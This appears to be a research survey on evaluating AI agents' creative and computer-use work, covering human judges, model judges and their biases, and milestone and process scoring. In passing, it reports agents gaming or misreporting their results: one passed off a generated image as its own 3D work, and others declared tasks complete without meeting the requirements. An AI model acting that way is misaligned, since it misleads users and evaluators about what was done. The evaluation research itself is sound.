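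The blind ranking is an advantage over the Remote Labor Index, whose judges know which version is the reference and may be harder on the other one. But the ranking is not completely blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. AI-made pictures can also have a recognisable look, so removing file names may not be enough to hide their source.

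To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |H_1 − H_2|

If one expert prefers the model's work and another calls it a tie, that counts as half agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8%. It would be about 56% if experts picked one of the three verdicts at random, and 50% if they tossed a coin and never declared a tie. So people with years of experience in the same occupation agree more than they would by chance, but still disagree a great deal.

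Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. A reliability figure measured on weak agents therefore does not carry over to strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues likewise expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest countering this with more experienced judges and more time.

The main drawback of human judging is already the time it takes. A judge needs an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether to accept a project, so grading one agent on all 240 projects with three judges takes about 137 hours of their combined time. GDPval used nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

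An employer's standards can replace a client's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design, by the standards Epoch applies to human work. In October 2026, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

All these verdicts depend on the brief containing most of what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a whole job. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, but very few people would describe a creative brief like "Paint a lighthouse at dusk" that way.

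### Rating by independent experts

Psychologists commonly grade drawings, stories and music with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile proposed. Several people who know a field rate a set of works, and researchers average the ratings. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls the technique a "gold standard" for measuring the creativity of such works.

*A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists Amabile's conditions. The task must be open-ended, leave room for novel responses and result in something that people can judge. The judges need experience in the field, and they must rate the works independently, in random order, and relative to one another instead of an outside standard. They should also rate qualities other than creativity, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal. For the lighthouse brief,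 five painters might each use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the same 30 pictures by different agents on all three qualities.

The judges don't need a definition of creativity. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of jazz improvisation, explains that the technique does not depend on any single theory of creativity and mirrors how real fields decide what is creative. Its judges compared the participants' solos with one another rather than with a Miles Davis solo. This is fair to beginners, but it makes scores from different sessions incomparable. A picture of a lighthouse that gets a 6 among weak pictures might get a 4 among strong ones. To track agents over time, researchers would have to include some of the same pictures in every session.

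Studies that use the technique usually find high reliability. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students with 20 hours of training rated drawings without knowing the experimental conditions. Their reliability was 0.92 for creativity, 0.93 for emotional effect and 0.80 for aesthetic value, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A high figure can hide a lot of disagreement, because it often describes the average of a panel and not a single judge. *Measuring creative imagery abilities* provides the numbers for both. Four trained judges scored 100 drawings on three criteria. The correlations between individual pairs of judges ranged from 0.53 to 0.88, but the reliability of the whole panel was between 0.90 and 0.92. A standard formula connects the two, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between pairs:

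panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the vividness of the drawings, r was about 0.71, which gives 4 × 0.71 / (1 + 3 × 0.71) ≈ 0.91. Judges' individual quirks partly cancel out in the average, so adding judges raises the result even if they agree no better than before. Ten judges with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 0.81. That may be good enough for ranking agents, but a user who shows one lighthouse to one of these judges can't expect the next judge to agree. *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, a study in art and design education, calculates reliability both for one expert and for the average of three, which is better practice.

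Averaging scores does not remove the tastes that judges share. If all five painters had learned at the same school to dislike flat colours, they would agree closely and mark down every lighthouse painted that way. The panel would look very reliable, but its score would partly measure the school's taste. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* raises the question of who is authorised to judge creativity, which can't be settled by measuring reliability.

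One reply is that creative fields have no higher authority than informed opinion. A client who wants a poster that other designers will respect needs to know what designers tend to like. This is convincing for professional work, but much less so for a personal brief, whose writer may love flat colours. Computer Agent Arena avoids the problem by letting the person who wrote the brief vote, though each pair of runs then usually gets only one person's opinion.

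A more varied panel also helps, because agreement between people with different training is better evidence than agreement between people with the same training. The three experts in the art education study came from art and design education, visual design, and cultural heritage or art history, but they first had a calibration session with scoring guides and example works. Such sessions probably make ratings more consistent, but some of the agreement then comes from teaching the judges to look at the works in the same way.

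### Seeing the work or the whole run

Judges who see only the finished work grade what the user will receive. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks with subjective results, annotators compare two interfaces that agents built from the same design. The interfaces appear side by side in random positions, and the annotators don't know which agent made which. Judges can still examine finished work quite thoroughly by using it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 votes between pairs of AI-built websites, all from people who had used the sites for one to ten minutes, which is long enough to find a dead button that a screenshot would not reveal.

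Access to the project file can reverse a judge's verdict. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator. The agent's 3D model was untextured and misshapen. Someone who saw only the picture could easily have accepted it. Under the lighthouse brief, judges have no such second file to check.

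Even an honest piece of work is imperfect evidence of its maker's ability. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* cautions that a creative product also depends on many individual and environmental resources. For a computer-use agent, an image generator can be the most important of these.

A recording of the run shows much more of this. Users of Computer Agent Arena would normally see an agent open a ready-made picture, as would CoArena's judges, who get both replays and both results. But a replay shows only what appeared on the screen. Wang and colleagues found that some of CoAct-1's errors occurred in tool calls that left no trace in the replay. An agent could likewise generate a picture in the background, and the viewer would see only the finished file.

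Watching the run can also make judges too generous. Some of the arena's users preferred an agent that failed in a sensible way, which is useful for a developer to know but doesn't help someone who needs the finished work. The separate question about correctness should limit this effect, but the same person answers it after watching the same replay, so a good impression of the agent's effort may influence both answers.

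The size of this influence is unclear because the arena's users always saw the run together with its result. In a related test, Wang and colleagues cut off 100 pairs of runs after 15 steps and had annotators vote on them again. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.71, but the cut also removed the results of longer runs. A cleaner experiment would have one group judge only the exported pictures and a second group judge the same pictures along with the recordings.

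Both groups would also need to know whether their votes should take into account how the work was made. Otherwise, two people who notice the same ready-made lighthouse may still vote differently.

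## Can a model judge the finished work?

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can grade a picture directly. Given the brief, the finished work and a question, it returns a verdict within seconds, while human judging takes many hours. But the verdict depends heavily on the question. When asked whether a drawing includes everything in the brief, a model may answer yes, yet still rank another picture higher when asked which is better. The verdict can also depend on things that should not matter, such as which of two pictures comes first.

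### Checking the picture against the brief

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents draw. Its benchmark, AgentDrawBench, has 200 prompts that range from photographic scenes and people to posters and diagrams. A vision-language model measures each picture's "structural fidelity" by answering a checklist of questions about the requested objects, their number and position, the text and the layout. It answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unclear" and points to evidence in the picture. The score is the share of all answers that are "yes", so an "unclear" lowers it as much as a "no".

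The checklist for the lighthouse brief might include the questions "Does the picture show a lighthouse?" and "Is it dusk?" A model can recognise dusk under a purple sky, which a script that measures colours can't do reliably. But a brief this short supports only a few questions, and a crude grey tower under a dim sky would pass them all. AgentDrawBench can use more questions because many of its prompts are more detailed, and some come with 20 questions each.

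*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai et al., 2026) uses a simpler judge for drawings that agents make on Android phones. In one task, the agent must draw a circle in the note-taking app Joplin and then a rectangle inside it, with all four corners exactly on the circle. Drawings of many sizes and proportions would be correct, so the benchmark has no reference image. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, sees only the task and a screenshot of the final canvas. It is told to check the shapes, content, colours and details, and whether the drawing is complete and has the right number of items. It then decides whether the agent completed the task.

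A companion judge for edited images has stricter rules. Any area the agent has to erase must end up pure white. If the agent has to circle the banana in a picture of fruit, circling other fruit as well counts as an error.

These tasks suit a model judge because they depend little on taste. But "exactly on the circle" is hard to apply to a drawing whose corners may be a few pixels off, and the judge's instructions set no tolerance. Gong and colleagues show examples of drawings the judge accepted and rejected, but they don't report how often it agrees with people. The drawing and editing category is also very small. Every agent scored either 0% or 11.1% on it, which fits one success in nine tasks, so a single wrong judgment would change an agent's score by 11 points.

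### Comparing two pictures

A checklist can give full marks to an ugly picture with the right contents. Zhou and colleagues therefore also have a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the agent's drawing with a picture that GPT-image-1, an OpenAI image generator from 2025, made from the same prompt. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the positions of the pictures swapped. The agent wins only if the judge prefers its drawing both times. If the judge changes its choice, the comparison counts as a tie. With W wins, T ties and L losses, the win rate is:

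win rate = (W + 0.5T) / (W + T + L)

Suppose an agent has 80 wins, 50 ties and 70 losses. Its win rate is (80 + 25) / 200 = 52.5%.

The win rate does not show how many comparisons were ties, but a very high or low win rate means that few were. GPT-6 Astra had a win rate of 6.0% on people and other organic subjects. Even if that came entirely from ties, they would make up only 12% of the comparisons, so the judge must have preferred GPT-image-1 in both orders at least 88% of the time.

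A win rate near 50% is much harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra refine its drawings with four times the usual budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The refined drawings had a win rate of 50.5% against its standard drawings. On 200 prompts, this could mean 101 wins and 99 losses, with refinement visibly improving about half of the drawings and making the others worse. It could also mean 21 wins, 160 ties and 19 losses, with the judge rarely having a consistent preference. Either way, the extra work brought little overall benefit. The checklist score also rose only slightly, from 85.6% to 86.8%.

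### How the criterion changes the verdict

The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results when it drew by writing JavaScript code. The last column is its win rate when the judge picked the better picture overall.

| Type of prompt | Checklist, GPT-6 Astra | Checklist, GPT-image-1 | Win rate against GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 13.0% |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 6.0% |
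| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 24.4% |
| Stylised illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 35.2% |
| Design and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 92.0% |
| All prompts | 85.8% | 68.8% | 47.7% |

GPT-6 Astra leads the image generator by 17 points on the checklist but wins slightly less than half of the overall comparisons. On prompts about people, their checklist scores are nearly the same, yet the judge almost always prefers the image generator. On prompts about objects, GPT-6 Astra leads by 15 points and still usually loses. Design prompts are the exception, probably because they depend on legible text and precise layout, which are easy to control with code.

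The overall win rate of 47.7% therefore depends a good deal on the mix of prompts, and a benchmark with more posters and fewer portraits would favour the agent. The win rate also depends on the opponent. The published win rates include no comparison with the newer GPT-image-2, which scores 90.7% on the checklist, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Zhou and colleagues also had the judge compare the pictures on ten narrower dimensions: artifacts, object form, anatomy, typography, perspective, light, material, scene physics, how convincingly the picture imitates its medium, and whether the scene makes sense. GPT-6 Astra's code drawings won 77.6% of comparisons on typography but only 15.4% on anatomy and 13.1% on material.

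These figures may partly repeat the overall preferences rather than explain them, because the judge compares only the dimensions that apply to each prompt. Typography presumably applies mostly to design prompts, which GPT-6 Astra wins overall, and anatomy to pictures of people, where it loses. A judge that ignored the named dimension and always picked the nicer picture could produce a similar pattern.

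A model judge may well rate overall quality even when asked about a single criterion. *VisionQ* (2026) tested judges that compare images by a named criterion. For two models without special training as judges, naming a different criterion changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points. A good test for AgentDrawBench would use pairs in which one picture has better lettering and the other is better in every other respect.

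None of the scores above are for an agent that used a mouse. AgentDrawBench has a version in which the agent operates JS Paint, a simple paint program, with clicks, drags and keystrokes, and cannot paste or import images. Zhou and colleagues show some of these mouse drawings and measure how similar they are to the code drawings, but they publish checklist scores and win rates only for agents that draw with code.

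For this measurement, they shrank each drawing to a 16 by 16 grid of grey values and correlated the grids. Mouse drawings and code drawings of the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.60 between different kinds of two-dimensional code drawings and 0.01 between drawings of different prompts. So the agent seems to choose similar compositions with either method. The grids are too coarse to show whether the mouse drawings are equally good.

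Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies largely on automated judgments with limited human verification. People would probably agree with a result as lopsided as 6.0%, but the automated judge's preferences could easily decide one as close as 47.7%.

GPT-6 Astra's own drawings beat the image generator only 13.0% of the time on scenes and 35.2% on illustrations. These results suggest that, on the lighthouse brief, a judge who sees only the finished pictures would tend to wrongly prefer an agent that imports a generated lighthouse over one that paints its own.

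### Scoring originality

A picture can match the brief and look good without being original. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) adapts a psychological test of creativity to measure originality in agents. The agent gets a small canvas with a starting shape, such as a few loose strokes or the outline of a pair of glasses, and has to turn it into the most original drawing it can. It draws black lines with commands for circles, polygons and other shapes, without using a mouse. It sees the canvas after every round and decides when to stop.

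Fourteen models each made five drawings for each of 30 starting shapes, 2,100 in total. People recruited online rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for creativity and for recognisability, without being told that AI had made any of them. The researchers asked them to judge how creative the idea was and to ignore artistic skill. The researchers then adjusted for strict and generous raters, averaged 12 ratings per drawing and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

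Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender needed many raters because individual opinions differed widely. Krippendorff's alpha for creativity was only 0.25. If 0.25 is also the typical correlation between two raters, the formula for panel reliability gives 12 × 0.25 / (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 0.80 for a panel of 12. This matches the reliability they reported.

To avoid collecting so many ratings, they also tried AuDrA, a model that other researchers had trained to predict people's creativity ratings of drawings. These are some of the results:

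| Who made the drawings | Creativity, rated by people | Recognisability, rated by people | Creativity, predicted by AuDrA | Ink compared with human drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 | +98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +137% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.77 | +268% |
| People | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.49 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.48 | −45% |

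On average, the models scored higher than people on creativity (0.56 against 0.41) but lower on recognisability (0.45 against 0.53). The comparison is rough, because the 300 human drawings came from an older collection with different starting shapes. The models' lower recognisability is also partly due to the brief, which asked only for originality. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna that viewers should be able to say what the drawing shows, its recognisability rose from 0.35 to 0.52, about the human level.

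AuDrA's predictions correlate at 0.80 with people's ratings of human drawings, the kind it was trained on. On the agents' drawings, however, its predictions mostly tracked the amount of ink on the canvas, with a correlation of 0.86. AuDrA ranked Claude Opus 5 first among the 14 models, while people ranked it eighth. In one run, Claude Opus 5 finished drawing a nesting bird early and then spent about 120 more rounds adding rain, until the rain crowded the bird. People rarely have the patience to keep adding strokes long after they stop helping, as an agent can, so a scorer trained on human drawings can use ink as a sign of creativity in such drawings without making many mistakes.

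Too much detail is also a fault in professional design. Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and got a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A judge that rewards detail would wrongly rate the model's chart higher.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender therefore built their own scorer, ViDrA-adapted, and fitted it to people's ratings of the agents' drawings. In one test, it learned from 13 models' drawings and scored those of the remaining model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings and ranked the models in almost the same order. That correlation is close to the maximum possible, because the ratings are noisy. Their reliability is 0.80, so even a perfect scorer would correlate with them at only about √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

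The new scorer is useful for more drawings of the same kind, including drawings by new models. AuDrA's failure is a good reason to collect some human ratings before using the new scorer on very different images, such as colour paintings made in GIMP.

The test also misses repetition because raters judge each drawing separately. GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in the titles of 92 of its 150 drawings, and GPT-6 Astra put a snail in 36 of its drawings. A single drawing of a snail may look original, but a user who asks for ten ideas would quickly notice the repetition.

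### Position bias

Model judges often choose a picture because of where it appears in the prompt. In *TASTE* (2026), six open models compared pairs of AI-made graphic designs. Depending on the model, the judge chose the same position after the designs swapped places in 44% to 87% of cases. The models agreed with the majority of professional designers only 51% to 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

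Stronger models' judgments also depend on the order in which images are presented. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measured how well models predict which of two images people prefer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy differed by 30.2 percentage points between the two orders, only slightly less than the gap for weaker models. The images came from the HPDv3 collection, which also supplied 40 of AgentDrawBench's prompts.

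The size of the bias varies with the material. According to *AesRM* (2026), the video-judging model UniRM reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in an aesthetics test and 10.4% in another video test. The bias also affects judges of text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

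In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images and picked the first one in 44.8% of calls, although an unbiased judge would have done so in about 27.8%. This bias persisted when the researchers replaced the letters labelling the images with arbitrary codes.

AgentDrawBench's rule of judging each pair in both orders prevents either side from profiting from its position. But it turns every verdict that depends on the order into a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If s is the share of such verdicts and c is the agent's win rate in the remaining comparisons, then:

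win rate = 0.5s + c(1 − s)

If the order decides half of the verdicts and the agent wins 90% of the others, its win rate is 25% + 45% = 70%. A biased judge can make a clear winner look only moderately better, so benchmarks should publish the share of ties along with the win rate.

Judging in both orders also can't correct a judge's poor taste. Even when the judges in *TASTE* gave the same verdict in both orders, they agreed with the designers only 55% to 66% of the time. A consistent verdict is still more likely to be right. In *When the Judge Acts*, the judge's advantage over random choice was more than twice as large on prompts where it chose the same image in every order.

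Examples of human preferences may help more. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes a method that uses such examples to write explicit grading criteria for the judge. With these criteria, a small Qwen model's accuracy in the presentation order where it did worse rose from 49.9% to 79.8%, though some position bias remained.

### Self-preference

A model may also favour its own work, which would be a serious problem for an agent that has to decide whether the lighthouse it made is good enough to deliver.

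A model that rates its own work above others' is biased only if that work is not better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality in a study of text and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too high, weaker Claude models hardly did so, and Llama 3 8B rated its own too low.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models' bias towards their own image captions also varied, from relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro to low in GPT-4o. In one case, Gemini gave a perfect score to its own caption, which mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the image. Qwen models also tended to favour captions by other Qwen models.

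*CAREBench* (2026), which has models grade answers about child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference. However, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference.

Most of these measurements concern text, so they provide little direct evidence about pictures. A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the agent's. AgentDrawBench does this in its main comparison, where a Google model judges pictures by two OpenAI models. VenusBench-Mobile uses Qwen3-VL-30B both as the judge and as one of the tested agents. This probably did not distort the drawing results, because that agent failed every drawing task.

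### Leniency

A lenient judge passes work that a careful person would reject. This matters a lot when the judge decides whether a single picture is good enough, but less when it compares two pictures, because it may be equally generous to both. The problem is especially serious if most of the work is bad. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of its tasks, and the judge passes all of that work but also 10% of the failures. The reported success rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

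In VenusBench-Mobile, nine agents each attempted nine drawing and editing tasks. Only four of the 81 runs passed, so the judge wrongly passed at most four, though it may have failed some good drawings. Agents that come close to the right result would be a harder test, because the judge would have to detect small faults.

A scorer can overrate one style more than others, as AuDrA did. It gave Claude Opus 5's dense drawings an average of 0.77, while people gave them 0.56. For human drawings, the gap was much smaller, at 0.49 against 0.41. Subtracting a constant from all of AuDrA's scores would therefore not have corrected the ranking.

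A human-graded sample used to measure a model judge's leniency should include work by the strongest agents and work in unusual styles. A judge that reliably rejects scribbles may still accept a polished picture of a person with six fingers on one hand.

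## How is the way an agent works graded step by step?

If an agent is asked to paint a lighthouse and leaves no PNG, it may have painted a good picture and failed to export it, or it may never have found the brush. To tell these cases apart, graders divide the task into milestones (called subgoals or checkpoints in some papers), which are intermediate results they can check separately. Some graders also give a process score, which rates how well the agent carried out the steps, regardless of the result. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what good progress looks like, which is hard when there are many good ways to do the task.

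### Milestones from experts' recordings

*CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 186 media-editing tasks in 7 programs, including Premiere Pro, Photoshop and After Effects (a program for visual effects). Agents see only screenshots and can use only the mouse and keyboard.

Ten professional creators designed the tasks and recorded themselves doing them. The recordings contain 3,484 actions, or about 19 per task, and the longest task took 239. Software matches each screen recording with a log of clicks and keystrokes and divides it into steps and milestones. A language model then compares screenshots from before and after an action and writes questions about what changed. The creators check and correct the milestones and questions. This produced 631 milestones, about 3.4 per task.

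For example, one instruction is to add a transition between two video clips and adjust it. The milestones are to find the effects panel, drag the "Cross Dissolve" transition to the point where the clips meet, and set the "Edge Feather" parameter to a given value. After the agent attempts the whole task, a vision-language model uses the record of the run to answer questions such as whether an "fx" badge has appeared on the clip and whether the slider now shows 71. An agent that misses any milestone fails the task.

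Hu and colleagues compared two model judges with professional creators on 300 runs. GPT-5.4 agreed with the professionals 98.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 99%. Chance probably explains little of this agreement. If about half of the runs passed, 98.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.97.

These judges did far better than the models that compared graphic designs in *TASTE*, which were barely better than chance, probably mainly because the questions here are much easier. One question is whether a slider for a glow effect has moved from 0.543 to 0.612, which a model can read from the screen without judging how the glow looks. The agreement is good evidence that the judges can tell whether an agent carried out a specified edit, but it isn't evidence that they can tell a good edit from a bad one.

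### Why an agent can pass the milestones and fail the tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 92.9% of the audio-editing milestones but only 33.3% of the audio-editing tasks. The other categories show no such gap, or a smaller one:

| Category | Tasks passed | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting | 100% | 96.7% |
| Importing and managing files | 71.9% | 81.4% |
| Timeline editing | 60.0% | 57.7% |
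| Effects and visual tuning | 58.6% | 53.7% |
| Audio and rhythm editing | 33.3% | 92.9% |
| Masking and tracking | 28.6% | 64.9% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors adding up over a long task, since one missed milestone is enough to fail it. This effect is real but too small to explain the gap. If an agent passes each milestone with probability 0.929, independently of the others, it should pass 0.929^3.4 ≈ 78% of tasks with the average of 3.4 milestones. A pass rate of 33% would require about 15 milestones per task.

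The counts behind the percentages make this explanation even less likely. The percentages are consistent with the agent reaching 13 of 14 audio milestones and completing 2 of 6 audio tasks. (The benchmark's description lists 23 audio tasks, so it must group them differently.) A single missed milestone could explain only one of the four failed tasks.

A better explanation is that the two columns cover different work. An audio task can also require the agent to import a file or move a clip along the timeline. If Hu and colleagues sorted milestones by their own type, a mistake in one of those steps would fail the audio task without lowering the score for audio milestones. The exporting row supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every exporting task but missed one of the 30 exporting milestones, which could only happen if that milestone belonged to another kind of task. So the agent could probably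 do most of the audio operations but failed at other parts of the tasks, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

Milestone scores therefore help find an agent's weaknesses, but they are a poor substitute for task scores. A user who wants a finished soundtrack gets little from an agent that adjusts the volume correctly but puts the clip in the wrong place.

Five agents averaged 36.0% on tasks in the four core editing categories (the last four rows of the table). Newer models would very likely do better.

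Even the task scores may be somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6's overall completion rate was 68.3%, but its verified accuracy was 11.6 points lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to agents declaring tasks complete without meeting the requirements. For milestones, the difference was only 1.6 points.

### Labelling every step

A milestone shows that the agent made progress, but not which of its actions helped. For OSWorld-Pro, Zhilin Wang and colleagues collected labels for each step of recorded runs. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Most of it is ordinary computer work across several programs, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation from the same figures.

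A language model splits the goal into subgoals, working from the wording of the task rather than from a demonstration. Each subgoal is something an agent can complete in a single program and a grader can mark as done or not done. People then correct the list.

Annotators produced 67,264 labels by answering four questions about each step:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in the current environment?
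3. Did the step make progress?
4. Did the step complete the subgoal?

Suppose the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. If the agent clicks "New Slide", it is working on the second subgoal. The click counts as progress if it brings the agent closer to adding the slide, and it completes the subgoal only if the required slide now exists. Rechecking the work normally doesn't count as progress unless it reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next.

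Zhilin Wang and colleagues then tested how well model judges could reproduce the labels. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, received all the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from a run at once. The table compares it with a human reviewer who labelled the same steps independently:

| Question | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
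| Feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Complete? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The scores are macro-F1, which is more demanding than the plain percentage of correct answers. For each possible answer, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that answer that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. These combine into:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

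Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. People called the subgoal feasible in 84.7% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would be right that often, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9, which is better, but not by a wide margin.

The judge called the subgoal infeasible too rarely, in 5.1% of cases compared with 15.3% for people. Even if all of its "infeasible" verdicts were right, it missed about two thirds of the cases that people found. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model without reasoning gave that verdict in 9.7% of cases.

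Some of these questions are also hard for people. A menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. Whether a step counts as progress can also be a matter of opinion. Zhilin Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could reasonably answer either way if an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug. Painting would probably raise this problem constantly. A painter depicting a lighthouse at dusk may first cover the canvas in dark brown, which makes the picture look less like the scene until the painter adds lighter colours.

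The judge's verdicts on completion are much more dependable than its progress labels. It correctly determined whether an agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer. OSWorld-Pro's main score relies on these verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 75.7%. Measurements of which actions were useful rely on the progress labels, so they deserve less confidence.

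### Grading the quality of the steps

An agent can complete every subgoal and still work badly. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn of a run on how well it serves the goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses the available information and whether the agent checks its results. Its 320 tasks involve tools such as simulated email and calendar services rather than a graphical interface, and each has a reference solution.

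In one task, an agent had to find a university paper and use it to calculate the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer in six turns, but it opened an irrelevant page in the third. That turn scored 0.066, which lowered the run's average from about 0.78 to 0.66. A grader that checked only the answer would have missed this mistake.

The scores are based on 12,541 written descriptions of good and bad behaviour. Human experts wrote these rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 used them as examples to write rubrics for the other tasks, and people reviewed the results. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the runs. On 50 turns, its scores had a correlation of 0.912 and a kappa of 0.851 with the average scores of three human experts. The experts agreed with one another about as closely, with a kappa of 0.874.

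When four different models graded the same runs, their whole-task scores had an average correlation of 0.81. This is strong agreement, but the sample is small and all the judges used the same detailed rubrics. The result suggests that the rubrics do a lot to keep judges consistent, though it doesn't show that they describe the best way to work.

ClawTrack passes a run only if both its process score and its outcome score are high enough, which is meant to filter out lucky successes. In creative work, this could easily penalise useful experiments. For example, a painter who tries three skies and keeps the third may end up with a better picture despite discarding two. Wu and colleagues do distinguish exploration that leads to a better plan from aimless repetition, and they acknowledge that their four criteria do not cover creativity.

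*CanvasAgent* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies process scores to image-making. Its agent calls 11 tools directly instead of operating a GUI. These include an image generator, an image editor, and tools for cropping, cutting out objects and reading text. During training, the finished image determines 40% of the score (30% for following the instruction and 10% for looking good), and the process determines the other 60%. Most of the process score comes from automatic rules, such as whether the tool calls are valid and refer to images that exist. The remaining 20% comes from a model that judges whether the steps were sensible.

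This judge receives the brief, the full record and, where available, a list of tools that the task should need. Its instructions limit the score for several faults:

| What the agent did | Limit on the trajectory score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Made only one tool call | 0.0, without exception |
| Claimed success after a tool error | Usually 0.3 |
| Replaced several required tools with one vague or shortcut call | Usually 0.4 |
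| Left out several key tools | Usually 0.5 |
| Skipped a check or revision that the brief requested | Usually 0.5 |

The first rule applies even if the image looks good. It makes some sense for tasks that need several tools, because an agent that generates a picture once and stops has not inspected or corrected it. But it also assumes that a single call is never the right way to work. In the same evaluation, GPT-Image-2, which produces an image directly, scored higher than CanvasAgent for appearance (0.895 against 0.762) but lower for following the instruction (0.799 against 0.869).

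Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with part of the score removed:

| Score used in training | Follows the instruction | Appearance | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 0.320 | 0.565 | 0.907 |
| Outcome only | 0.421 | 0.652 | 0.357 |
| Both | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.849 |

The agent trained only on process earned the best trajectory score but made the worst images. A judge can therefore score an agent's methods highly even when the agent produces the wrong picture. Process scores still seem useful in training, because the agent trained on both process and outcome made much better images than the one trained on outcome alone. Some of that improvement may come from learning what the judge scores highly, since Qwen3.5-Plus was the judge in both training and testing. In a small evaluation of 12 tasks, people also preferred CanvasAgent's images to those of two models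 without this training, but they did not rate the versions in the table.

### What the record reveals

The record of a successful run can still show problems that a user would care about. In one OSWorld-Pro run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, while MiniMax M3 averaged 21.2.

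The step labels also show where an agent is weak. For Claude Opus 4.7, 86.3% of clicks made progress, but only 41.0% of drags and other pointer movements did. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 92.5% and 74.3%. Brush strokes are drags, so an agent with Opus 4.7's results would probably have trouble painting in GIMP even if it knew exactly what to paint. The picture alone would not show whether the agent had planned badly or controlled the pointer badly.

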